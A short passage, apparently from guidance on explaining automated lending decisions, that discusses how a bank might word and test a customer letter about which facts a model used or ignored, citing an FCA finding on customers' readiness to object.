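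The letter includes the sentence about savings, rent and reasons for applying because the FCA found that people who saw only the facts and rules a model had used were less likely to object to what it had ignored. Listing some of the ignored facts may prompt people to object, but the FCA didn't test a letter that combined such a list with the rule. The bank should therefore test its letter with and without the sentence.

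Readers may well rate the second letter lower for tone. The bank could add the first letter's expression of sympathy to it and repeat the test. If readers prefer the new version and answer the questions just as well, the bank should send that one.
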